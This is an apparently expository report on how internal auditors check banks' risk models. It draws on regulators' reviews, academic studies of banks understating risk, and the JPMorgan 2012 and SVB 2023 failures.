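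The Federal Reserve's procedures for its stress-test models required developers to respond to the most serious objections before anyone used a model, and then gave validators three weeks to check the response. But the Federal Reserve OIG found that validators had been unable to check changes that developers made late in the yearly cycle. It recommended that staff decide which late changes were material and have validators check all of them.

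The OIG also read a sample of the validation reports and found that the validators needed to make the limits of their work clearer to management. It asked for a section on these limits in every report. If the validators found no problem with a model's behaviour in a recession, the reader needs to know whether they tested it and were satisfied or had no suitable data. In its 2022 review of other models, the Federal Reserve OIG recommended a formal system for tracking validators' findings. Without such a system, it is hard to tell whether an objection was resolved.

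### Late validations, exceptions and limits on use

The auditors use the dates in the inventory to work out which validations are overdue, then compare their list with the one management gave the board. They should also compare this year's inventory with last year's, because a manager can take a validation off the overdue list by moving its due date. The OCC told examiners to check whether management's reports included the number of overdue validations and the number of bank models in use without any validation. The count alone doesn't show how much of the bank's business depends on the overdue models. If 12 of 300 validations are late, that is only 4%, but those 12 bank models might support 40% of the bank's lending.

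For each exception, the auditors find out who approved it, when it expires and what limits apply until then. The OCC suggested that a bank should either prohibit a model with significant unresolved problems or allow it only under tight constraints. An auditor who finds such a model in use therefore asks for evidence that the constraints worked the whole time the exception was in force, including the weeks before the audit began.

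The auditors can often test limits on a model's use against complete records. Suppose the validators have restricted the default formula to companies with at least three years of accounts. The auditors obtain records of all 6,000 company loans that the bank approved with the formula last year and search for borrowers with fewer than three years of accounts. If they find 140, the limit failed. The auditors don't need to draw a sample or judge the formula, and the lending managers will find the result hard to dispute.

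The IIA suggests that auditors ask a user to type in impossible entries and check whether the software gives the warnings it is supposed to. It also has them compare the list of people who can open a bank model with the list of current employees, to find anyone who has left but still has access.

### Whether the validators ever changed anything

Auditors can use an organisation chart to check that validators are independent, but they need to look at what happened after past validations to learn whether anyone listens to the validators. If the validators approved 58 of 60 bank models without conditions over three years, restricted two and rejected none, the developers may be very good, or the validators may have learned not to object.

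Auditors can't settle this from the numbers, so they look for cases in which validators disagreed with someone powerful. They ask validators in private about dropped objections, and compare draft reports with final ones to see whether the criticism became milder. They also look at how the bank resolves disputes. The OCC described an arrangement in which one person oversees both developers and validators, and a committee votes on their disagreements, typically without that person voting. If the bank has such a committee and the validators have lost every vote, the auditors should read those cases closely.

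The OCC also noticed that developers and validators have very similar skills and therefore tend to consult each other informally. This can make the two groups less independent, even if the organisation chart doesn't change. But forbidding all contact would be a mistake, because validators need to ask developers why they made their choices.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general found several weaknesses by interviewing validators. In the 2014–15 cycle, about 85 people validated the stress-test models alongside their normal jobs. The Federal Reserve's validation unit had already pointed out that large banks generally employ full-time validators. The inspector general reported that managers graded the validators' work but did not formally share the grades with them. One validator scored so low that he was supposed to receive feedback before validating again. He told the inspector general that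 he received no formal feedback, and he validated models again the following year.

The Federal Reserve planned to rely mainly on full-time validators, which would give them more time but leave fewer people to rotate between models. Many of the validators the OIG interviewed had already checked the same model in consecutive years, and six of the ten stressed the need for fresh scrutiny. For some models, only a handful of people in the Federal Reserve System had the necessary knowledge, and one of them was about to retire. The OIG recommended that the Federal Reserve record who could validate what and make sure that each model received fresh scrutiny over time.

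### How deep to go

So far the auditors have mostly read documents and traced cases through the bank's records. They can examine a model more thoroughly by repeating some of the tests, or more thoroughly still by building their own model.

| Depth | What the auditor does | Can detect | Cannot reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Reads policies, the inventory and validation reports | Missing reports, late validations, tests that validators left out | A false or mistaken result in a complete file |
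| Tracing a case | Follows an objection, a code change or a loan through the bank's records and software | Fixes that nobody installed, ignored limits, dropped objections | A wrong calculation that everyone accepted |
| Re-performing selected tests | Repeats a calculation from the original data | Arithmetic errors, altered data, results that staff left out | A badly designed test, or an assumption that has not yet caused errors |
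| Building an alternative bank model | Estimates the same quantity by a separate method | Doubtful assumptions, missing variables, a poor choice of method | Mistakes common to both models, or the reason the validators missed a fault |

Suppose the validators reported that the default formula predicted 200 defaults and that 205 occurred. An auditor who reads the report sees a good result. By tracing the case, the auditor confirms that the validators ran the test before the bank approved the formula and that the right committee saw the result. But when the auditor recounts the defaults from the loan records, the total is 260, because the validators left out loans that the bank had sold to debt collectors. An auditor with an alternative model might also discover that the formula ignores interest rates and will probably fail when they rise. The auditor would still need evidence about real borrowers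 to choose between the two models' estimates.

The rule against duplicating the validators' work clearly permits reading and tracing, but how it applies to re-performance is less clear. The IIA says that auditors are not accountable for performing or repeating any model risk activities. Yet it also gives them a checklist that includes independently performing a bank model's calculations and repeating each step staff took to combine and transform the data. The most natural way to reconcile the two is that auditors have no duty to repeat the validators' work but may repeat parts of it to check whether it is reliable.

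On that reading, the amount of work auditors repeat matters as well as the kind. They can repeat two back-tests out of 60 to check the validators' work, but repeating all 60 would be doing the validation again. Building an alternative model normally goes too far, even for a single formula, because comparing a model with alternatives is part of the validators' job. If the auditors think an alternative is necessary, they can recommend that the validators build one, then check that the validators did so.

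### Counting the bad days again

An auditor can learn a lot from a small re-performance, such as a back-test of trading losses. The imaginary bank also trades bonds, and every evening its risk staff estimate how much it could lose the next day. Their measure is the 99% one-day value at risk, an amount that the loss should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, the bank should expect 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceedances.

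The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, classifies a yearly count of up to four exceedances as green, five to nine as yellow, and ten or more as red. A count outside the green zone casts doubt on the bank's model and can increase the capital the bank must hold.

The bank reports four exceedances. To check this, the auditor obtains the 250 estimates as the computer stored them each evening, and the 250 daily profits or losses from the accounting department. The auditor doesn't get either set of figures from the risk staff, because they prepared the report being tested. The auditor then counts the days on which the loss was larger than the estimate and finds six.

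The auditor compares the dates of the six exceedances with the bank's report, which includes four of them. On one of the missing days, the risk staff replaced the original estimate with a higher one after the loss. They left out the other day as a data error but kept no record of what the error was. Before reporting a failure, the auditor has to rule out an innocent difference in definitions. A bank can count exceedances using its actual trading results or the results it would have had if its holdings had stayed the same all day, and the two counts may differ. If the auditor has used the definition that applies to the bank's report, the correct count is six and the bank model belongs in the yellow zone.

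The auditor has shown that the bank's report was wrong without re-estimating anything. The bank's model may still be sound, because even if the true chance of an exceedance were 1% each day and the days were independent, six or more would occur in about 4% of years. But the misreporting is a serious finding either way, because the error favoured the bank and nobody caught it before the report went out.

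The recount can't detect a wrong assumption that hasn't yet affected the results. For example, the bank may assume that when one group of its bonds loses value, another will gain. If that holds all year, the assumption causes no exceedances, however badly it might fail in a crisis. *The Three Lines of Defense Against Model Risk*, a white paper by the company Fairly for organisations adopting AI, makes the more general point that these estimates rely on past data and tend to fail when markets collapse.

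Even a correct count can miss a faulty model. If the true chance of an exceedance were 2% a day, twice what the bank claims, the count would still fall in the green zone in about 44% of years. The count also ignores how far a loss exceeds the estimate, so a loss $1 over counts the same as one $500 million over. For reasons like these, the 2011 guidance, which the OCC reprinted in its handbook, told banks to use other tests as well, such as checking whether exceedances came close together. Six in a fortnight would suggest that the bank model reacts too slowly when markets change. The auditor doesn't have to run all these tests but should find out whether the validators did.

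### The report and what happens next

The auditors finish by writing a report, and the IIA says the board should receive a copy. The report should give the audit's objectives, scope, results and conclusions, and any recommendations or action plans. If the auditors found no material weakness, a summary is usually enough for the board. Even a summary should state the scope prominently, so that a director who reads that model risk management is "satisfactory" can see that the auditors opened 45 files and repeated two tests.

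A good finding also gives a cause. If auditors report only that twelve validations are late, management may finish those twelve and have another twelve late next year. If they add that the validation team has eight people for work that needs fourteen, the board can decide how to address the shortage. The OCC told its examiners to look for common causes behind seemingly isolated errors, then leave the bank to find out how far the problem extends. Similarly, if auditors find three ignored limits in a sample, management should search the remaining records.

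The Federal Reserve OIG ended its 2015 review with eight recommendations and named the division responsible for each. Managers generally agreed with the recommendations and said they had already completed some of the work. The OIG planned to check later whether the managers' actions were adequate, as an internal auditor should.

The depth of that later check matters as much as the depth of the original audit. Suppose the auditors reported the 140 loans to young companies, and management replied that it had corrected the lending software. The auditors could close the finding after reading the new instructions to staff, but they would learn much more by waiting six months and searching the loan records again.

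Supervisors now depend more heavily on these checks. American Banker's *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* quotes the Federal Reserve OIG describing a new approach that relies on banks' internal auditors to confirm that managers have corrected the problems examiners found. The Federal Reserve OIG (2026) reported in July that Federal Reserve staff will give priority to checking corrections at large and foreign banks whose internal audit lacks a satisfactory rating. At a bank with a satisfactory audit rating, the internal auditor may therefore be the last person for some time to check whether a correction works. The OIG may review how well the new approach works.

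## What reviews across many banks found

Outsiders can't easily tell whether internal audits catch the errors that matter. The best evidence comes from people who examined bank models after the developers, validators and auditors had finished with them. Supervisors have inspected models at many banks at once, and economists have compared banks' risk estimates with those of other banks or with the losses that followed.

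### Two hundred inspections in the euro area

Between 2016 and 2021, the ECB inspected the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors worried that banks with similar loans were calculating quite different requirements for reasons unrelated to risk. According to the project's final report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of all the banks that the ECB supervises directly.

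Of the 200 investigations, 161 concerned credit risk, the category that includes the imaginary bank's default formula. Another 31 concerned trading losses, and eight the risk that a trading partner fails to pay. Banks had too many credit models for the ECB to inspect them all, so it chose those that covered large sums or seemed to perform badly, judging performance partly from the work of the banks' own validators and auditors. The ECB wanted the chosen models to be representative, and they covered 66% of the relevant lending. But a selection that favours suspect models will probably turn up more faults than a random one.

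The inspectors made the same data requests and used the same techniques at every bank. Experts from the ECB, usually joined by experts from a country other than the one that had led the visit, then checked each report for consistency. These steps were meant to ensure that the same fault counted equally in every country.

The project produced more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation, and the ECB rated about 30% of them severe. Of the investigations of models for households and small companies, 67% led to at least one severe finding about the probability of default, and 95% led to at least one about the share of a loan that the bank loses after a default.

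The second estimate is harder because the bank has to follow each bad loan for years and add up what it recovers. Suppose a borrower can't repay €100,000, and the bank replaces the loan with a new one on easier terms. If the bank's records don't connect the two, the old loan may look as if the borrower repaid it in full, with no loss. In about a third of the cases the ECB analysed, the bank could not connect a restructured loan to the original.

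Nobody would notice this by reading a summary of the model's performance. In its *Status update on TRIM* (2018), a letter to the banks, the ECB noted that inspectors found many such faults during "intensive walk-throughs" of the calculations. That is some evidence for tracing individual cases, as a careful auditor does, although the ECB did not test whether a lighter review would have missed the faults.

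Still, the ECB concluded that banks could generally keep using their models. More than 70% of the investigations into household and small-company models ended without a severe finding on how the bank calculated its default rates. The ECB restricted the use of some models or required banks to adjust the models' results upwards until they had corrected the faults.

### What the €275 billion measures

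The ECB estimated that its restrictions, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would add about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets. A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of its loans and other assets, each multiplied by a percentage that depends on its risk. Supervisors set minimum capital as a share of this sum. If that share is 8%, a €1 million loan requires €80,000 of capital at a risk weight of 100% and €40,000 at a weight of 50%.

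When a bank that uses its own models estimates a lower probability of default, it gets a lower risk weight and so needs less capital.

Risk-weighted assets rose by €275 billion, or 12% of the risk-weighted assets that the inspected models covered. At a capital requirement of 8%, the increase requires another €22 billion of capital. On average, it cut the banks' ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets by 0.71 percentage points.

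The €275 billion estimate does not measure the size of the banks' errors. The ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models* explains that the estimate excludes the effect of the ECB's orders to correct faults, which depends on how each bank carries them out. The estimate also includes some changes that the banks had requested, because the ECB combined 81 of the 200 investigations with such requests.

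The ECB intervened at once when a fault led to too little capital, but it had much less reason to hurry when a fault led to too much. Its restrictions were therefore likely to push the total up, so the increase also does not prove that banks' errors usually favour the banks.

### Auditors at 55 banks

In a separate part of the project, the ECB reviewed governance, including validation and internal audit, at 55 banks. It recorded 639 deviations, meaning practices that did not match its reading of the rules, and sent every bank a letter about them. It also made 45 formal findings of outright non-compliance at 21 of the banks, and later dropped one after the bank produced evidence. Validation accounted for 14 of the 45, more than any other subject.

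The ECB found that some banks' internal auditors did not assess the rating systems often or well enough to decide which ones needed an in-depth review, and that some audit units lacked staff or skills. The 2018 letter gives figures for these problems and for some of the weaknesses in validation and change control.

| Weakness | Banks affected |
|---|---|
| Audit lacked the resources for a relevant assessment of the requirements | 36% of 55 |
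| Audit did not review some of the rating systems | 31% of 55 |
| Audit did not regularly review certain aspects of the rating systems | 22% of 55 |
| No policy on model changes, or no notice to the supervisor of important ones | 29% of the 21 with formal findings |
| No evidence of yearly back-testing for some rating systems | 24% of the 21 |
| No strict separation between validators and staff who develop or monitor models | 19% of the 21 |
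| Too few resources for robust validation | 14% of the 21 |

Most strikingly, the second row shows that about 17 banks had rating systems their auditors had not reviewed, even though EU law already required a yearly audit review. Auditors can't know which models are riskiest if they have never looked at some of them. Banks therefore can't justify these gaps with a common explanation for shallow audits, that the auditors concentrated on the riskiest models.

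These figures describe banks in 2016 and early 2017, and they come from questionnaires, documents and short visits. Questionnaires are a weak way to judge an audit, because a bank can truthfully report that its auditors reviewed the default formula even if they never traced a single loan. For models of the risk that trading partners will fail, the ECB instead examined validation and governance during the on-site investigations. All eight investigations led to at least one finding on those subjects, and in 60% of them the findings were severe. The sample is small and the models were unusually complicated, but the results suggest that the lighter review of the other banks may have missed a good deal.

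The ECB thought that governance was generally a secondary cause of unjustified differences between banks' results and that modelling choices mattered more, though it admitted that it could not demonstrate this. The view is plausible, since a late audit, for example, does not change a model's formula. But it covers only differences between banks, and banks can share the same error. If every bank left out the legal costs of recovering bad debts, their results would agree but all be wrong. Governance can also affect modelling choices, since a developer who expects a tough validator may choose more carefully.

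The ECB launched 78 model investigations in 2024 and found weaknesses in how banks quantify risk and in their computer systems, according to a summary by PwC Legal. The ECB announced in *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025) that it would gradually start more investigations on its own initiative, instead of at a bank's request. Its revised guide to internal models also sets expectations for audit, including periodic reviews and sampling, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2025).

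The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2025) covers the models that banks use to estimate future loan losses in their accounts. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CFO letter thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2025), the regulator considered model risk still elevated and urged banks to question whether their processes respond to changing risks. The regulator drew on reports from the banks' auditors, so its feedback criticises the models and does not assess internal audit.

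### German loans that looked safer when it paid

Supervisors' findings show that faults remained, but not whether the faults skewed results in the same direction. Economists have looked for such a bias by testing whether banks report less risk when they gain more from doing so.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used a gradual change in the German rules. From 2007, German banks could apply to calculate their required capital from their own estimates of default instead of fixed risk weights. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank reported estimates both for portfolios where a lower estimate reduced its required capital and for portfolios where it did not.

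Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 had opted for the new method. The researchers looked for companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, when one bank's loan was already under the new rules and the other's had not yet moved to them. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower for loans under the new rules, which used the estimates to set required capital. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

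The lower estimates understated defaults. Between 2008 and 2012, the average estimated default rate for loans under the new rules was 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. For the loans still waiting, the average estimate was 2.6% and the yearly default rate was between 1.9% and 2.6%. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for loans under the new rules by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

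The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated. This evidence is less direct because the researchers inferred the interest rates from company accounts and repayment records. Still, it suggests that the people who priced the loans knew something that the official estimates left out.

Supervisors delayed approval of these models until they were satisfied with them. Each bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and had to validate it every year after approval. The approved models were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, so a validator who tested only how well they ranked borrowers by risk would have judged them favorably.

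Behn and colleagues do not allege outright fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate did not change significantly, so an auditor who searched for staff marking down old estimates would probably have found nothing. The understatement was worse among loans that banks granted after the reform. In 2010, estimates for loans from the first year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans from the year before.

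The bias was largest at banks short of capital and on loans to companies with low estimated risk, where banks gained the most from it. For those companies, a small reduction in the estimate produces a relatively large reduction in the risk weight.

### Disagreement among American lenders

In the United States, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) studied syndicated loans, in which several banks each lend part of the money. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, the study compared a bank's estimate of the borrower's default probability with the median estimate among the lenders.

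Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Estimated default probabilities differed by as much as one percentage point between a bank with low capital and one with high capital. A difference that large could change the risk-weighted amount of a typical loan by 33%.

Plosser and Santos found that a bank's risk estimates tended to be lower when its capital was lower, even after controlling for persistent differences between banks. They included this control because low-capital banks might simply be more optimistic in general, rather than bending their estimates. The link was stronger for private companies, where banks have more room for judgement, and low-capital banks' estimates explained the interest rates on their loans less well. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reports the same link.

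Unlike the German comparison, this one judges each bank's estimates against those of other banks, so if most lenders understated a borrower's risk, an honest estimate would look too high. Some banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital.

Other researchers found less of a pattern. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks and found that they disagreed widely about the same loans, but that only a few banks' default estimates were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, attribute such disagreement partly to different credit models and private information about the borrower, as well as to incentives. So if an auditor learns that another bank rates the same company as riskier, that is only a reason to ask questions.

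### More bad days when capital is short

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted bad trading days, as the imaginary auditor did. They collected reports from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks, covering 497 bank-quarters between 2002 and 2013. Each bank reported its 99% one-day value at risk, which losses should exceed on about 0.63 days in a quarter of 63 trading days.

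The average was 0.09 in 2002–06 and 1.52 in 2007–09, which shows a failure during the crisis. The overall average of 0.54 looks excellent because it combines the two periods. An auditor who pooled ten years of back-tests could miss a similar failure.

The researchers then tested whether a bank's capital at the start of a quarter predicted its exceedances in the months that followed. A fall in capital of one standard deviation (a typical-sized movement in the data) was followed by 1.17 more exceedances in the next quarter, about twice the overall average. Greater risk-taking alone should not cause this, because a bank that takes bigger risks should state a bigger possible loss and still exceed it on one day in 100.

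Banks that were badly prepared for the crisis may have lost capital and had poor models at the same time, which could explain the pattern innocently. To separate this explanation from incentives, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones, which a bank crosses at its fifth exceedance in a year. A bank with four exceedances has a strong reason to avoid a fifth. After the fifth, it has less reason to avoid more, because it already faces many of the consequences of crossing. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceedances in the next quarter as banks just below it.

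The test assumes that model quality does not also change sharply at that point. This is reasonable but not certain, since a bank with five exceedances may have a slightly worse model than a bank with four. But such a small difference probably doesn't explain a gap of almost five times.

The likely mechanism is ordinary modelling judgement, since these models involve choices such as how many years of market history to use. When banks had little capital, the losses they stated responded less to recent market volatility. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova likewise found that banks with little capital tend to choose less conservative methods for these models.

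A choice of this kind can be defensible on its own. Suppose a bank makes three choices, each within the rules, and each lowers its estimate of risk by 8%. Together they lower it by 22%, because 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 is about 0.78. An auditor who checks whether the bank documented and approved each choice will pass all three.

### How far to blame the auditors

The ECB's findings may prove little about internal auditors, because the ECB itself attributed some of them to unclear rules or to national differences in how banks had understood the rules. For example, money that a bank recovers three years after a default is worth less than money it recovers today, so the bank has to discount it at some interest rate, and banks used many different rates. The European Banking Authority, which writes detailed guidance for banks in the EU, published its guidance on the subject only in November 2017, after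 the inspections had begun. An auditor who compared a bank's rate with the rules in 2016 would have had little to report.

This excuse doesn't cover everything. A bank shouldn't need special guidance to connect a restructured loan to the original. The ECB's *Interim update on the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM)* (2019) also reports data quality problems at every bank investigated by then, and auditors are used to checking data.

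The harder part of the objection is that nobody observes the errors that audit prevented. Suppose one bank began with 100 faults and its internal checks removed 80, while another began with 25 and removed five. ECB inspectors would find 20 faults at each, although the first bank's checks removed four times the share of faults. An ECB finding also doesn't show that the auditors missed the fault. They may have reported it to managers who did nothing, and the ECB used auditors' results to identify weak models.

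The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of how good the auditors were. The findings do show that serious faults remained in important models after all the banks' internal checks, so a director should not treat a clean audit as proof that a model is sound. The objection does not affect the evidence on missing staff and unreviewed rating systems, because that evidence concerns the audits themselves.

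The three academic studies do not isolate the effect of internal audit either. That would require comparing the bias in estimates at banks with strong and weak audit units, and accounting for the likelihood that banks with strong auditors are better run in other ways. The studies do show that the errors that remained despite internal audit were not random. Careless mistakes should make some estimates too high and others too low, but the German and American estimates were lower where banks gained from it, and trading losses exceeded banks' estimates more often when capital was short.

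An auditor can look for that pattern without building another model. A single bank's auditor can't see how other lenders assess the same borrower, but can compare the bank's official default estimates with the interest rates it charges. The auditor can also list every recent modelling choice, note whether it raised or lowered required capital, and check how much capital the bank had to spare at the time.

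Suppose 17 of the imaginary bank's last 20 choices lowered it. If the choices were independent and each equally likely to go either way, a result at least this favourable to the bank would occur less than once in 700 times. There may be a good reason, such as developers replacing crude, cautious assumptions with better data. The auditor should ask the validators what explains the pattern and whether they had ever looked at the 20 choices together.

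## Two banks where the checks on models failed

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. Each bank had recently changed one of its models in a way that lowered its measured risk without reducing the risk itself. Investigators later published far more about the banks' internal checks than outsiders normally see, including criticism of internal audit.

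### JPMorgan's new risk figure

The losing trades belonged to JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The bank measured the office's value at risk every day and set a limit on it. In January 2012, both the office and the bank as a whole exceeded their limits. Managers temporarily raised the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million instead of telling the traders to reduce their positions. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), they did this because they expected a new bank model to give a lower figure.

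The bank approved the new model in late January. A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the office's value at risk then fell from $132 million to $66 million. The drop came from the change of model, as the office had not sold half its portfolio. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2013), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings, states that the bank kept the limits it had set under the old model. If a new model halves the measured risk of every position, keeping the same limit has the same effect as doubling it under the old model.

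The traders used the extra room to expand the portfolio. Its net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later, according to the Senate subcommittee. The office stayed within its value-at-risk limits but broke others. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April.

### Dividing by the wrong number

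A JPMorgan management task force investigated, and its January 2013 report describes how the bank built the new model. The developer had never built a value-at-risk model. He asked for more support and did not get it. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data by hand from one to the next.

One of the spreadsheets contained a mistake. To estimate how much a position might lose, the model needed to know how much certain rates usually moved from day to day. The developer meant to divide each day's change by the average of the old and new rates:

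(new − old) / ((new + old) / 2).

The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead:

(new − old) / (new + old).

The second result is always half the first. If a rate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%, the intended formula gives a change of 9.5%, and the spreadsheet gives 4.8%. Every rate that passed through the faulty formula seemed to move half as much as it did. For a single position, value at risk is roughly proportional to the size of these movements, so it would also be about half as large.

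The task force did not attribute the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million to the mistake. It could not tell whether the mistake affected every instrument, and it thought that changes in the correlations between positions would have offset some of the effect. The new model also differed from the old one in other ways, and the bank had expected it to produce a lower figure. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter as $129 million, instead of the $67 million it had published in April.

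### The reviewers who saw the spreadsheets

JPMorgan's validators, the Model Review Group, examined the new model before approving it. They noticed that staff were running it by hand, a process they described as "error prone", but approved it anyway, with an action plan that required the office to automate the calculation. According to the task force, the reviewers had no basis for believing that the office could do this on schedule, and neither they nor the office's risk managers checked later whether it had.

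The reviewers also asked for only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results closely enough. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried because the office was pressing for approval, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the operational problems. Effective challenge failed because the reviewers had enough expertise to spot the weakness but let the model go into use before anyone had fixed it.

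Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies, also argues that the review tested whether the new method was defensible but gave too little weight to the fact that it would make the office proposing it look less risky. That benefit doesn't prove the office acted in bad faith. Offices often have good reasons to improve their models, and the new rules on bank capital gave this one a reason to update its method. But when an office over its limit proposes a model that halves its measured risk, the validator should ask for more evidence than usual.

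### What JPMorgan's auditors had said

Internal audit examined the London office where the traders worked. According to the Senate subcommittee, on March 30, 2012 the auditors rated the office's controls over market risk and valuation as needing improvement. They reported that staff were using unapproved models to calculate risk, including value at risk, and had not properly documented their methods. They also criticised how the office checked the prices traders put on their own positions.

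These findings were sensible but came too late to prevent much. The head of the Chief Investment Office had told the traders to stop trading a week earlier, when the portfolio was already too large to sell without heavy losses. The findings also concerned approvals, records and procedures. The Model Review Group had approved the new value-at-risk model, so an auditor who checked only for approval would have had no reason to object to the model.

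The OCC later found the bank's internal audit of these trades "not effective", and listed inadequate model risk management as a separate failing. On the same day, the Federal Reserve (2013) ordered the bank's parent company to improve internal audit, particularly of the Chief Investment Office. American Banker's *Are Regulatory Orders Against JPMorgan Just a Slap on the Wrist* quotes a passage of that order about deficiencies in how internal audit assessed the office's controls and in how the bank oversaw the validation of its models.

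The OCC did not say which tests the auditors had run, but some of the corrections it demanded suggest what it thought was missing. It required the auditors to identify changes in trading and large increases in risk promptly. Each audit needed people with enough experience across the bank to recognise when one business had weaker controls than another. The auditors also had to document how they chose controls and samples for testing, and make sure corrections dealt with the underlying cause of a problem.

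The OCC set more detailed requirements for the models. Reviewers had to have explicit authority to challenge developers and could not rely unduly on what developers told them. Before anyone used a value-at-risk model that depended on spreadsheets or other manual steps, the bank had to put safeguards in place, and a control officer had to confirm them with a signature. The bank had to document material changes to a model's method well enough for someone to audit them. It also had to search at least once a year for models that broke these rules. A bank might reasonably have adopted most of these measures after reading the 2011 guidance, which was less than a year old when JPMorgan approved the model.

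### What a closer audit could have found

An auditor who read the approval papers in February 2012 would have found the office's promise to automate the calculation. The auditor could then have asked for evidence that the office had kept it, and there was none. A visit to the staff who ran the model would have shown them still pasting in data, which the auditor could have reported without understanding derivatives.

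Following one day's figure from the market data to the risk report would also have shown the auditor how weak the spreadsheet controls were. The task force found that staff often changed formulas and code. The auditor could have picked one of these changes and asked who had approved it.

Neither check would necessarily have exposed the faulty division. Someone had to repeat a calculation to find it, but not the whole model or even a difficult part of it. Anyone who saw the spreadsheet report a change of 4.8% for a rate that had risen from 1.00% to 1.10%, an increase of about 10%, would have had reason to question the developer. The rule against duplicating validation seems to leave auditors free to do this kind of selective re-performance, which would have taken a few hours if the auditor had chosen the right cell.

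A small sample would usually miss a mistake in a single calculation, but a mistake repeated across many instruments is easier to find, and the auditor had a good clue about where to look. The bank still had its old model, so it could get an alternative estimate without building another model. The obvious step for the auditor was to request a breakdown of the $66 million difference, showing how much came from each change of method. Anyone preparing it would have had a fair chance of discovering that part of the difference had no good explanation.

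All of this assumes that an auditor was there at the time. The traders built up most of the position within about two months of the model's approval. A bank could have scheduled its audit for the following autumn and still met the Federal Reserve's later advice to audit high-risk areas every 12 to 18 months. A large fall in measured risk at an office that has just exceeded its limit is a better reason to start an audit than a scheduled date.

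### Deposits that were supposed to stay

SVB's model involved no comparable slip. Knowing how a bank measures the danger from rising interest rates helps explain what went wrong. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds, paid for with $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of shareholders' money. The bonds have a duration of six years, so they lose about 6% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. A two-point rise would cost the bank about $12 billion.

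The deposits offset part of that. When market rates rise, customers who leave their money in accounts that pay almost nothing give the bank cheap funding, which is worth more the longer they stay. So the bank also assigns a duration to the deposits, based on how long it expects customers to leave them at low rates.

| Assumed duration of the deposits | Gain on deposits | Loss on bonds | Net loss | Share of the $10 billion lost |
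|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $7.2 billion | $12 billion | $4.8 billion | 48% |
| 2 years | $3.6 billion | $12 billion | $8.4 billion | 84% |
| 0 years (customers leave at once) | $0 | $12 billion | $12 billion | 120% |

The bank owns the same bonds in every row, but it can cut the measured loss by more than 40% by changing its assumption from two years to four. It is insolvent if the customers leave at once.

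Since 2017, SVB had repeatedly exceeded its own limit on one such measure, the economic value of equity. In April 2022, a month after the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, SVB lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits based on a deposit study. This lowered its measured risk but not its actual risk. The Federal Reserve (2023), which reviewed the failure, judged the change poorly supported. SVB's deposits had grown very quickly, so it had little history from which to predict what the new customers would do. The customers were also unusual in that many were young technology companies, which spent their deposits when investors stopped funding them.

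The assumption soon looked doubtful. SVB's accounts show that deposits that earned no interest fell from about $126 billion at the end of 2021 to $81 billion a year later, as customers spent their cash or moved it to accounts that paid more. On March 9, 2023, after the bank announced a loss on the sale of bonds, customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Regulators closed the bank the next morning. The assumption of a longer duration had made it easier for managers to keep a large portfolio of long-term bonds when they still had time to reduce it. It did not cause the run, and no reasonable deposit study would have predicted one on that scale.

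### Supervisors' findings at SVB

Federal Reserve examiners criticised SVB's internal audit in May 2022, weeks after the change to the deposit assumption. They called the problem a "matter requiring immediate attention", the more urgent of their two labels for findings. In their view, the auditors did not challenge managers enough or give the board's audit committee sufficient and timely analysis of how the bank managed its risks. At the same time, they issued equally urgent findings on the board's oversight and the risk management programme.

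This judgement covered the audit department as a whole, so it does not show whether the auditors had examined the interest-rate model or, if they had, what they thought of the deposit assumption. But it makes it less likely that they would have pressed managers hard on that assumption. SVB also had no permanent chief risk officer for much of 2022, so the second line lacked someone with the standing to object.

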